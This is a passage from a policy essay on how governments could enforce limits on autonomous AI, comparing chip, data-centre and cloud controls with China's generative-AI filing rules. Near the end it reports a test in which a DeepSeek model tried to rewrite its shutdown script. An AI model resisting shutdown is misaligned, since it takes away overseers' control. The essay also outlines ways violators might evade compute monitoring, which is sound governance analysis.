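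A ban might also do little about the AI that authoritarian governments already use. *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* (Barez, Friend and colleagues, 2025) lists city-wide face recognition, software that removes social-media posts in real time, and systems that try to predict crime. A camera network that reports a match to a police officer is tool AI, so it would stay legal. Software that deletes posts without human approval might fall under a flat ban on autonomy, but limits on computing power would probably not cover it. Governments could keep most of these systems and use them to look for people who break the ban.

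To limit abuse, Scher and colleagues propose multilateral control, narrowly defined powers and transparency. Those safeguards are plausible for a treaty that mainly covers data centres and a small group of researchers. They would be much harder to maintain under a ban that covered home computers, where inspectors would need access to the private files of people they had no reason to suspect.

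## The view that chips and companies can be controlled without watching citizens

Many supporters of limits on AI think governments could leave home computers alone and police specialised chips instead. A handful of companies make these chips, and most end up in large data centres owned by known firms. Both stages are chokepoints, where controlling a few actors controls many. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes inspectors who would work alongside staff in laboratories and data centres, examine the hardware and question employees, as inspectors do at nuclear plants and banks. The essay compares an unapproved training run to a plane trying to take off without air-traffic control noticing.

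If controls on chips and companies work, a government can enforce a ban without real-name registration or an internet filter, and China's head start in watching its citizens matters much less.

### Why chips suit control

Anyone who has a model's files can copy them for almost nothing, but chips have to be manufactured, shipped, paid for and plugged in, and officials can count them. An H100 cost about $31,000 in 2025 and draws about 700 watts. Running 100,000 of them takes 70 megawatts before cooling, and the substations and transmission lines that deliver that much power are visible in satellite images.

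AI chips also depend on few suppliers. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs the vast majority of them, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors they contain. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print those processors. Two or three companies dominate the market for the fast memory that AI chips need. China's own emerging supply chain already produces some notable AI chips.

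Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips from the factory rather than relying on finding secret data centres. Distributed training, which splits one training job among several sites, is improving, so a violator might not need a single conspicuous building but would still need the chips.

### Factories and export licences

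Under the Scher draft, monitors would follow every new AI chip from fabrication through testing, packaging and sale until technicians installed it in a declared data centre. If monitors could not track a plant's output, the plant would have to stop making AI chips. At this stage governments would be watching a small number of companies and their employees.

Taiwan is an awkward case because it makes most of the chips and its diplomatic status would complicate signing a treaty. Scher and colleagues suggest copying its arrangement for nuclear inspections. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits international inspectors under a separate agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

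Export licences extend control to foreign buyers. The United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and in early December 2026 Congress was close to tightening the rules. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported that House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales to China of chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months. Washington was still allowing sales of the older H200 case by case. The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chip-making machines from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and would give allied governments 150 days to align their own controls. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the package on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).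 None of the bills had become law by then.

Congress designed these measures to hold China back, but a global ban would need China's help. A ban could still use the same licensing offices, customs checks and company records.

Smugglers have evaded the existing controls on a large scale. Scher and colleagues estimate that they had probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China by late 2025. Even 100,000 would be enough for 6,250 clusters of 16 chips, the largest size the draft leaves unmonitored. If they were all in one building, 100,000 H100s could perform 10^24 operations, the draft's limit for training a new model, in about three hours. Faisal reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China.

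Smuggling might be easier to stop under a shared ban, because a treaty would oblige the Chinese government to look for smuggled chips, which American export controls do not. But somebody would still have to find the chips smuggled into China before the treaty took effect.

### Checking where chips are

A chip could also report its own position. In the method Scher and Thiergart describe, servers in known places send the chip a message and time its reply, which the chip signs with a secret key. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers a server in Frankfurt within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of it. The owner can delay a reply to make the chip seem further away, but cannot make it seem closer. The check reveals the chip's rough location but not what it is computing, so it intrudes less on privacy than most forms of monitoring. Its main weakness is that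 anyone who extracts the key can answer from another machine in the right place.

The third bill attached to the defence package, the Chip Security Act, would require some form of location check for advanced chips sent abroad. The draft bill listed facility inspections, company statements and signals from the chips themselves as options. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives never put this in writing. On 30 November Nvidia announced that specialist cloud companies outside the United States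 would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for American government audits.

Older chips are harder to track. Nvidia could send them tracking software in an update, perhaps bundled with security fixes, but owners could refuse to install it. Scher and colleagues expect such software to work better against private violators than against governments, whose engineers could probably defeat it.

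### Registered data centres

The Scher draft would have each government keep a register of every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, listing its location, the number and type of its chips and, where possible, their serial numbers. Governments would update these registers at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before anyone moved chips. Owners would keep their chips, but a firm with a few dozen in an office might have to move them to a larger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

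Under this approach, governments would watch data-centre operators and their staff. Democracies already accept this kind of inspection in other industries. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations two inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant, and American meat producers cannot slaughter animals unless government inspectors are on site. Neither rule requires the government to watch people who use electricity or eat meat. Supporters cite such precedents to argue that a democracy could control AI lawfully.

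How easily a government could find a cluster on its own territory depends on the cluster's size. Scher and colleagues give these estimates:

| H100-equivalents | Time to perform 10^24 FLOP | When officials would register it | Most useful ways of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | Sales records, satellites, inspections, interviews |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 | Sales records, satellites, inspections, interviews |
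| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Sales records, inspections, interviews |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | Inspections, interviews, sting operations, watching the black market |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Payments to owners who come forward, sting operations, watching the black market |
| 1 | 32 years | Never | None |

Mandatory reporting would also help with every cluster size except a single chip. The estimate for clusters of about 16 chips does not fit the draft's deadline, which gives governments 120 days to find every larger cluster.

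Officials can find the largest chip clusters by looking at buildings and company accounts. Finding the smallest requires officers who pose as chip dealers, and informants who know the repair shops and smugglers. A state with many police and informers would probably do better at this, so authoritarian states would keep part of their advantage even in a system built around hardware.

### Checking who rents chips

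American export controls restricted the sale of advanced chips, but foreign customers could still rent the same chips from cloud companies. In June 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026).

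The government then went further without waiting for Congress. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese AI firms and other restricted customers from using advanced American chips remotely, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Political Wire's *U.S. Moves to Limit Remote Access to Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the rule as interim. McQue's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) reports that Megaspeed International of Singapore is one company suspected of selling such access to Chinese customers. The AI Overwatch Act would also restrict remote access.

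A cloud company can apply such rules only if it knows who its customers are. Checking a few large corporate accounts is fairly easy. Enforcing the Scher draft's lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP, above which training needs approval, would be harder. A run of that size takes about 2,800 chip-hours, and a customer could divide it among four cloud companies, each of which would see an ordinary 700-chip-hour job. To notice the pattern, the companies would have to pool their records or send them to a regulator, much as banks report suspicious transfers. This would be far less intrusive than a camera in every home, but the government would be monitoring customers as well as companies.

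### Inspecting what the chips are doing

The same chips can train a new model or answer questions with an old one, so inspectors need to know how the owner uses the chips as well as how many there are. Scher and Thiergart describe a way to check this. The operator declares what each chip did, and inspectors rerun a sample of the declared jobs to see whether the results match. The operator then has to show that the unexplained chip time was too short for a forbidden run.

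A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 280,000 chip-hours, so to rule out an unreported run of that size, the operator would have to account for all but 4% of those hours. For a run of 10^22 FLOP, the operator would have to account for all but 0.04%. The margins would be smaller if a violator spread the run over several months. Inspectors would also need to rerun jobs on a computer that both governments trusted, because the jobs might contain commercial or military secrets.

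They could avoid some of this by restricting the cables between chips. Chips that train a model together exchange huge amounts of data, while chips that answer questions only have to send out text. Groups of 128 chips, for example, could have fast links within the group and a slow link to everything outside it. Each group could still serve existing models, but the slow link would keep it from taking part efficiently in a large distributed training run. Inspectors could confirm this without reading anybody's code or conversations.

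Chips with built-in monitoring could eventually replace most resident inspectors. Scher and colleagues think secure versions would take another two to five years to develop, so an agreement signed before then would depend on resident inspectors.

### How quickly the limits would wear out

Scher and colleagues assume that the computation needed to train a given model falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take 10^22 after about 4.2 years (3^4.2 ≈ 100). From then on, somebody could match today's prohibited model in a week on 16 chips without reporting it to anyone.

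A government could lower the limit on cluster size to keep pace. After three years, however, 16 chips would have to become 16 / 27, or about 0.6 of a chip, and people cannot own 0.6 of a chip. Suppose the draft's restrictions on research cut the yearly fall from threefold to 1.3-fold:

| | Threefold fall each year | 1.3-fold fall each year |
|---|---|---|
| Time until a 10^24 FLOP model takes 10^22 | 4.2 years | 17.5 years |
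| Cluster limit after three years, to match 16 chips today | 0.6 of a chip | 7.3 chips |
| Time until the matching limit is one chip | 2.5 years | 10.6 years |

The 1.3 is an assumption, since nobody has tried such restrictions. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* guesses that making the research illegal would reduce the effort going into it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. Progress might not slow by the same proportion, because a single discovery can matter a great deal. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. At the slower rate, another discovery of that size would use up 7.5 of the 17.5 years.

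Scher and colleagues set the limit at 10^24 because they expect models of that size to be safe with 2025 methods, so these periods don't measure the time until a disaster. If danger began at 10^26, and the compute needed to train such a model fell threefold each year, it would reach 10^22 in about 8.4 years.

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year, a much faster decline. That is the cost of using a finished model to answer the test questions. The formula above concerns the computation needed to create a model, so the 13-fold figure doesn't apply to it. For police looking for illegal agents, though, the cost of use is more relevant.

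China's experience under export controls shows that better methods can make up for weaker hardware. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares DeepSeek-V3, which took about 2.8 million chip-hours to train on Nvidia's H800, with the American model Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 30.8 million on the superior H100. The Chinese model performed as well or better. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figures, and its chief executive has said the ban on advanced chips is a bigger problem for the company than money.

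### Whether chip limits could slow research too

Researchers need chips to test new algorithms, so a cap on chips might slow the algorithmic improvements that make the cap less effective. Peter Barnett, who also co-wrote the Scher draft, tested this idea in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025). He listed 36 innovations in the initial training of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he used the paper that introduced it to estimate how many operations the experiments took and how powerful the hardware was.

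About half of the innovations would have been possible under a cap of 8 H100s, half the cluster size the draft allows without monitoring. A quarter needed a negligible number of operations because they were more efficient ways of doing the same mathematics, though testing some of them took a lot of hardware. The researchers who developed the transformer in 2017 used eight older chips with less than a tenth of the computing speed of one H100. Peter Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

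The study could err in either direction. It counts only published experiments, so it misses the failures before a success and much of the later work to check that an idea held up in larger models. It also leaves out the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. But researchers with few chips would probably use them more carefully and look for ideas that need little computing power to test.

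Caps might also restrict research more in future. Among innovations that needed significant computation, the number of operations required grew about 2.5-fold a year. If the trends continued, the typical innovation in 2028 would need the equivalent of about 1,000 H100s. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* adds that many ideas work in small experiments but fail in large ones, so people with only a few chips would struggle to tell which of their ideas were good.

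The same paper considers clusters of about 8 H100s "effectively undetectable", so governments would have to find forbidden research partly by watching researchers. Its 28 candidate methods, some of which it warns may prove undesirable, include interviews, search warrants, lie detectors, and monitoring software on work computers at organisations that might do such research. These methods would apply mainly to the small group of specialists whom Scher and colleagues want governments to monitor. Most citizens would notice nothing, but governments that used such methods on researchers would no longer be controlling only chips and companies.

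### The gap between making models and using them

Chip controls are much weaker against people who run existing models as agents. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, so even the largest open-weight models, at about 1,000 gigabytes, would fit on a cluster that would not have to be registered under the Scher draft. Sixteen chips draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car, so the owner's electricity use would not reveal the cluster.

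In a registered data centre, the restriction on cables would not stop forbidden agents from running. An agent is an existing model that keeps producing outputs, and slow external links are enough for that. Inspectors who checked only for training could miss a building full of these agents.

Controls on use would be harder to verify as well as more invasive. Scher and colleagues write that checking whether someone is creating a new model is much easier than checking that an existing one is not doing something dangerous. In August 2025 they thought this mattered little, because the models then available did not seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. That assumption quickly became outdated, and by June 2026 *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* predicted that AI systems would be doing a substantial share of AI research by the time any agreement took effect.

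Companies could still block some kinds of use. If a developer keeps its model's parameters secret, users have to go through the developer or its partners. A government could order the developer to withdraw its agent products and require security that keeps the parameters in the data centre. Customers might still connect their own agent software to an ordinary question-answering service. To stop them, the company would have to work out whether a person or a program sent each request, probably by examining the requests. Many AI companies already scan conversations for signs that a user wants to make biological weapons. Scanning for autonomy would be much broader, because a flat ban covers agents that book restaurants as well as agents that break into banks.

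If someone runs an open-weight model on rented chips, the cloud company would have to do the monitoring. It can see who pays and how heavily the chips are used, but not necessarily what the customer's software does. If users run the model on their own chips, no outside company is involved in running it.

A government could gradually shrink this last group. AI chips usually last a few years, so if manufacturers sold new ones only to registered data centres, the private stock would wear out. Ordinary computers would remain, and extending the controls to them would require the policing that this approach was supposed to avoid.

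### How much of the authoritarian advantage remains

Controlling chips and companies could remove most of the authoritarian advantage in enforcing a ban on large training runs, at least for several years. Enforcement would require sales records, inspectors and cooperation from a few manufacturers, all of which rich democracies can obtain. Democracies may even have an advantage, because Nvidia is American and the most important makers of chips and chip-making machines are in Taiwan, the Netherlands and Japan. American officials could begin with Nvidia's sales records, while Chinese officials would also have to find up to a million chips that importers had good reason not to record.

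Speed would still be a problem for democracies. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and it had not become law 19 months later. If the computation needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, it would have fallen more than fivefold in that time. According to Faisal, Nvidia lobbied in 2025, with White House support, to remove a similar measure from the defence bill. As Mann's account of democratic states would predict, the resistance came from a powerful company rather than from citizens defending their privacy. The executive can sometimes move faster, as it did with the Commerce Department's interim rule, but a later administration could reverse such a rule more easily than a statute.

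Chokepoints reduce the advantage much less if the ban covers running agents. A democracy could stop companies from selling agents and make cloud firms check their customers, which would probably end most commercial use. But it would still have to find people who run open-weight models on their own machines, and a state that already watches its citizens would keep most of its head start in finding them.

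## How far China's AI filing system could carry a ban

On the first day of a ban on autonomous AI, China's cyberspace regulator could use its filing records to contact the providers of all the country's main chatbots. But China designed the filing system to control the AI output that reaches the public. It covers few people who run agents privately, and its tests reveal little about autonomy.

### How the system grew

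The system began with recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses which videos, products or search results a person sees. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a survey of Chinese AI law (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026), lists the five kinds of algorithm covered by rules in force since March 2022. Four generate, recommend, rank or filter content, and the fifth makes dispatching decisions, such as which rider gets a delivery order. A company must file details of its algorithm within ten working days of launch if the service could sway public opinion or mobilise people.

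In January 2023 China added rules for "deep synthesis", software that generates text, voices, music, images or virtual people. Both the firms that offer such a service and the firms that supply its technology have to file. A ban on autonomous AI would need to put the same duty on both kinds of firm, because one company often makes the model and another makes the software that turns it into an agent.

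The Interim Measures for generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. A draft that April would have required every provider to undergo a security assessment before offering generative AI to the public. The final text requires one only for services "with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities", according to the Library of Congress (2023). Officials interpret that phrase broadly enough to include general chatbots. But a provider's duties still depend on its possible influence over the public, and a program that quietly moves money between bank accounts may have no such influence.

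### What the security assessment measures

The assessment mainly tests what a model writes. A standard that China's cybersecurity standards committee published in February 2024 requires providers to prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. Testers ask the model at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. The provider must also prepare at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. When tested on a sample from each set, the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and at most 5% of those it should answer.

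The 31 risks include subversion of the state, discrimination, infringement of other people's rights and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. They do not include a system's ability to act without a person's approval. The committee warned providers about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, but it set no pass mark for any of these behaviours.

More questions would not fix this, because a model that answers all 2,000 perfectly can still become an agent once a programmer adds scaffolding. To test for autonomy, assessors would have to give the model tools, set it a long task and see how far it got. They would also have to repeat the test whenever better agent software appeared, since the same model might then get much further.

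### Filing, registration and removal

A company that offers its own model to the public needs a full filing with the national regulator. A company whose app sends requests to a model that someone else has already filed needs only a lighter registration with the local cyberspace office. Both have to display the model's name and its number prominently in the app or on its product page, as the Cyberspace Administration of China explained in *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Beijing officials had cut the average time for a full filing to two months by February 2026, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

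The register of apps might be more useful for a ban than the register of models. Many commercial agents are apps that connect somebody else's model to email, calendars and shops. Local officials could ask each registered company what its app lets the model do, and order the company to add an approval button or shut the app down.

App stores help check whether AI services have filed. In April 2026 the regulator began a campaign against AI abuses, including failure to file or register. By early July officials had acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps and agents, and Huawei had added a check of filing status to its app store, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). The regulator also opened a channel for the public to report violations.

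The total gives little indication of how evenly officials enforced the rules. Ma and Zhang (2026) report in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* that Shanghai alone had removed more than 14,000 non-compliant agents by 26 June. If both figures are right and count the same things, nearly all the removals happened in Shanghai.

The campaign's second phase dealt mostly with fake news, vulgar content and harm to children. By 2 September officials had acted against about 2,400 more websites and apps, and Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and vivo were re-testing samples of the apps already in their stores, as Xinhua reported in *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026). Companies that refused to correct violations faced warnings, fines, removal from app stores or closure. In one group of cases that came close to a ban on autonomy, officials penalised accounts that promoted software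 for running social-media profiles automatically, with the AI posting and commenting as if it were a person. They objected to the spam and fake opinion, and would probably have allowed the same software to answer a shop's customers.

### How many services are on file

The register has grown quickly. The table combines the Cyberspace Administration's own count for October with the regulator's totals as reported in MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) and Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). The figures for the end of 2024 and for June come from subtracting later additions from later totals.

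| Date | Filed services | Registered apps |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 28 February 2026 | 796 | 481 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

A short list of AI providers can cover a great many users. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao had more than 382 million monthly users in the first half of 2026, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's AI Sector Attracts Over 95 Billion Yuan in Financing* (2026). An order to ByteDance would change what all of them could do. Commercial AI in China therefore has chokepoints much like those in chip making, and the government already knows where they are.

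At the end of June the list held 1,586 filed services and registered apps, but officials caught almost nine times as many products breaking the rules in the campaign's first phase. Many were caught for offences other than failing to file, and some were agents that users had created on a platform with a valid filing. Even so, the comparison suggests that an approved service can contain thousands of smaller ones that no official has reviewed.

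### OpenClaw in March

Chinese officials acted twice in 2026 against systems called agents, using different powers each time. In March they warned state bodies and banks not to install OpenClaw on office computers, as Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026) reported. Some local governments were subsidising its use at the time. Filing could not have kept OpenClaw off those computers, because users can download it free and connect it to a model of their choice. The regulator can summon a company that hosts OpenClaw for customers, but when people install it themselves there is no provider to summon. The warnings relied instead on the state's authority as owner or employer.

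Filing may already cover similar software on phones. On 23 September the regulator announced three newly filed AI services that run on phones, including "YOYO Claw", according to Yicai's *网信中国：3款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案* (2026). The name suggests an agent like OpenClaw. If so, software of this kind had an official filing number about six months after the security warnings.

### The July shutdowns

In July, two of China's largest technology companies switched off their chatbots' "agents", which could be mistaken for a ban on autonomous AI. On 3 July, ByteDance told Doubao's users that its agent feature would close on 15 July. The next day, Alibaba announced that Qwen would disable humanlike and user-created agents on 10 July and its other agent functions on 15 July.

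Most of these agents were characters. *Are we human?* (Chen, 2026) describes how a user could give the chatbot a name, a personality and a way of speaking, then treat it as a tutor, assistant, role-playing partner or companion. Some were customised for particular tasks, but a chatbot with a fixed personality mainly talks, so it would usually count as tool AI even if its user became attached to it. Some users objected to the shutdown because they were losing a long-time companion.

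The new rules that took effect on 15 July concern this attachment. They cover services that simulate a human personality to provide "sustained emotional interaction", and require protection against addiction and checks for underage users. Workplace assistants, customer-service bots and research tools are exempt unless they also offer such interaction. An agent that ran a company's accounts for a week without human approval could therefore be exempt.

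The episode does show how fast large platforms can withdraw a popular feature. Alibaba disabled user-created agents six days after announcing the change, though both companies had known the rules since April. The platforms also seem to have gone further than they had to, since Qwen closed its broader agent functions as well as the humanlike ones. Closing everything may have been easier than sorting thousands of characters into legal and illegal ones. If companies reacted the same way to a ban on autonomy, officials would have fewer borderline cases to judge, and users would lose some legal tools.

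Regulation may not have been the only motive. Liu Dingding, an internet analyst whom Ma and Zhang interviewed, suggested that the companies also wanted to spend less on products with little commercial future. The companies had no plans to give up agents in general. In June ByteDance had launched a paid version of Doubao with agent capabilities, and it would presumably resist an order to close this new source of revenue more than an order to retire some chatbot characters.

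### Rules for agents that act

China has begun to regulate the kind of AI agents that a ban would cover. In May, three government bodies issued guidelines that define an agent as a system capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction and execution. Ma and Zhang report that the guidelines also give users the right to know and veto an agent's decisions.

A right of veto is much weaker than a requirement for approval. Suppose an agent plans to cancel twelve software subscriptions. If its user has to approve each one, the agent must wait for twelve answers, but if the user only has a veto, it can cancel all twelve while the user is asleep. A ban on autonomous AI would forbid the second arrangement, which the guidelines allow. Regulators could require approval without inventing a new kind of rule, but this would make agents much less useful.

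On 26 June the State Administration for Market Regulation released China's first national standard for connecting agents to one another. The standard has seven parts, including one on identity codes, and would give agents a unified system of identification, according to *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026). Its main purpose is commercial, since companies that use standard components should be able to build agents more cheaply and bring them to market sooner.

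Identity codes could still help the police. Banks, shops and messaging services could refuse any automated visitor without a valid code, and officials could cancel the code of an agent that broke the rules. An illegal agent would then have to pass for a human, perhaps by using its owner's browser and password. Websites already try to tell people from bots, with mixed success. The codes also wouldn't stop an agent that worked only on its owner's files.

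In September the government issued version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which lists risks and recommends ways to reduce them. In the China Daily interview *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), law professor Wen Yuheng said the framework focuses more on agents because their actions now have effects outside the computer. The framework also recommends stronger safety management for open-source AI. It is not mandatory, though Wen expects that regulators may use it as a benchmark. If China wanted to restrict agents, its officials could use the framework's terms and list of risks, but they would still have to write the prohibitions.

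### What the filing rules leave out

The Interim Measures apply to services for the public within China and exclude research and internal applications, as the law firm Han Kun (2023) pointed out when the measures appeared. These exclusions matter little for censorship, because a model that no outsider can use will not spread forbidden opinions, but they would matter a great deal for a ban.

| Activity | Position under the filing rules | What a ban would need |
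|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot or agent service | Full filing if it could sway opinion | A test of autonomy as well as content |
| App that uses a filed model | Local registration | A check on what the app lets the model do |
| AI that a manufacturer builds into a phone | Filing | The same test as for public services |
| Agent inside a laboratory or company | Exempt | A duty to declare it, and inspections |
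| Service offered only to foreigners | Outside the rules | A rule based on where the system runs |
| Downloaded model on a private computer | No provider to file it | Police work, or limits on publishing models |

The research exemption is the most serious gap for anyone who fears losing control of AI. A laboratory can build a highly autonomous system and use it for months before deciding whether to sell it. The regulator would first hear of the system when the laboratory prepared a public launch, and might never hear of it if there were no launch.

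Beijing could quickly close this gap in the written rules. The Cyberspace Administration and six other bodies issued the Interim Measures as ministerial rules, so they could rewrite them without a legislative vote. China's state planning agency said in July 2026 that it would speed up work on a general AI law, according to Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). A duty to declare powerful internal systems would affect perhaps a few dozen laboratories, few enough for inspectors to visit them all.

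Covering ordinary businesses would take much more work. In September and October 2026, officials completed 357 filings and registrations, or about six a day. At that rate, processing a million companies with internal agents would take more than 460 years. An online form would be far quicker than a review, but officials would have to rely on companies to report themselves.

Local governments already have a gentler way to bring business use into the system. The Beijing Economic-Technological Development Area, a district for high-tech industry, refunds half of what an organisation spends on using AI models, including models run on its own servers, up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000). Applicants qualify only if the model has a filing with the national regulator, according to the area's *2026年上半年人工智能“模型券”办事指南*. Companies therefore have a reason to choose a filed model where the law does not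 require one, and to tell officials that they are using it, although a firm with a forbidden agent would not apply.

The filing system can reach some models on personal devices. In July the regulator announced filings for seven services that run on phones, including Apple Intelligence, as Beijing News reported in *网信部门发布7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案信息* (2026). Filing works for these services because a manufacturer installs the software on millions of phones and can change it with an update. No supplier has that control over a model that someone downloads and runs at home.

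Chinese officials seem fairly relaxed about people who run AI models at home. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks they are confident that a dissident with a private model could do little with it. To reach many people, the dissident would have to post on platforms that verify identities and monitor content. The most capable models can also need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity.

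This reasoning works for propaganda but much less well for autonomous AI. Propaganda is harmless until it reaches an audience, so the government can ignore private models and police the platforms. An agent can break into a foreign company's network or copy itself to rented servers without addressing any Chinese citizen. One person can also run a capable agent on much less hardware than a public service needs, because it doesn't have to serve thousands of users at once. China's existing controls would catch some of these agents through their network traffic or payments. But officials have not had to look systematically for privately run models, because these were never much of a threat to censorship.

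### Control over open-weight models

Because a filing covers a service, officials may learn little about how the same model behaves once downloaded. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, tested a DeepSeek model in November 2026. The model tried to rewrite the script meant to shut it down 12% of the time with the provider's filters on and 40% of the time without them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). A downloaded model comes without those filters, so its behaviour could be closer to the higher figure.

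It would be easier to stop the developer from publishing the model in the first place. Webster has no doubt that the Chinese government could do this, by legal or other means, and infers from the continuing releases that officials have so far found the risk acceptable.

China is now developing a legal means through export law. On 16 October 2026, its Ministry of Commerce proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including large models, agents and computing clusters, in *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026). Until the controls take effect, companies have to register before they transfer such technology abroad or license it for use there, naming the recipient, the country and the intended use. By 22 October, DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas, according to a social-media account linked to state television that ChinaTechNews cited in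 *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

The strictest part of the draft would prohibit exports of agents designed for highly sensitive settings, such as national defence, and of the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data. PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026) reported that exports of models with two trillion parameters or more could face restrictions. A size threshold is easy to check but a poor guide to autonomy. A programmer can run DeepSeek-V3 as an agent, even though it has 671 billion parameters, about a third of the threshold.

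At present the ministry intends to allow almost all exports. A spokesperson told Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, that open-source releases would qualify for automatic licences, so companies could in effect export as soon as they reported. Technology that is already public would be exempt, as would access from abroad through websites and apps. A Chinese company could therefore run an agent service for foreigners that neither the filing rules nor the export rules would cover.

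*No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), an opinion column in The Straits Times, interprets the draft as showing that Beijing could shut off the flow of open models if it wanted to. That seems right for future models from established companies. But an export refusal that kept a model from foreigners would not by itself stop the developer from sharing it inside China. A domestic ban would need a separate rule on publication, and neither rule could recall copies people already have.

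### Beijing's interest in agents and open models

The Chinese government would have to want these changes, but its current policy is to spread agents as widely as possible. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, set a target of more than 70% adoption of agents, smart devices and similar applications by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, according to a broker's note by Jin, Wang and colleagues (2025). In July 2026 the city of Beijing issued measures to speed up development based on agents, and Wuhan drafted its own measures to support agents. Shanghai's 2026 subsidies help companies rent computing power to build agents, according to the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市经济信息化委关于组织2026年度上海市“模塑申城”工程相关补贴申报工作的通知* (2026).

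Open-weight models serve other national interests. Webster points out that they put Chinese technology into workflows around the world, attract investors and talent to Chinese start-ups, and undercut expensive American rivals. They also suit a country short of chips, because if foreign users run a Chinese model on their own hardware, its developer can save processors for training the next one.

Officials could change their minds as the models get stronger. In July, Xi Jinping called for more openness in AI, but in the same speech asked for better measures against loss of control. Mark Witzke, a technology policy researcher at the University of California San Diego, told Shen (2026) that China might come to regard open models as too dangerous to release once they posed the cyber and biological risks of the leading American systems. DeepSeek has started preparing for that judgement. On 3 December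 it published conditions for releasing its most capable weights. These include restrictions on open release, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). A model that DeepSeek clears for its own website will need a separate internal approval before anyone can download it.

This is a company policy, and DeepSeek still says it is committed to open weights. But the policy shows that a Chinese developer can separate the two decisions, which the state would also have to do under a ban. A regulator could make DeepSeek's second approval a legal requirement and apply it to other companies.

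Subsidies in Beijing and Shanghai help companies install models on their own servers, which the filing rules don't cover. Each year of promotion therefore adds to the number of private agents that officials would have to find if the policy changed. Officials could probably remove agents from Doubao within days. To find the private ones, they would have to rely on subsidy records, whatever companies chose to declare, and ordinary police methods.

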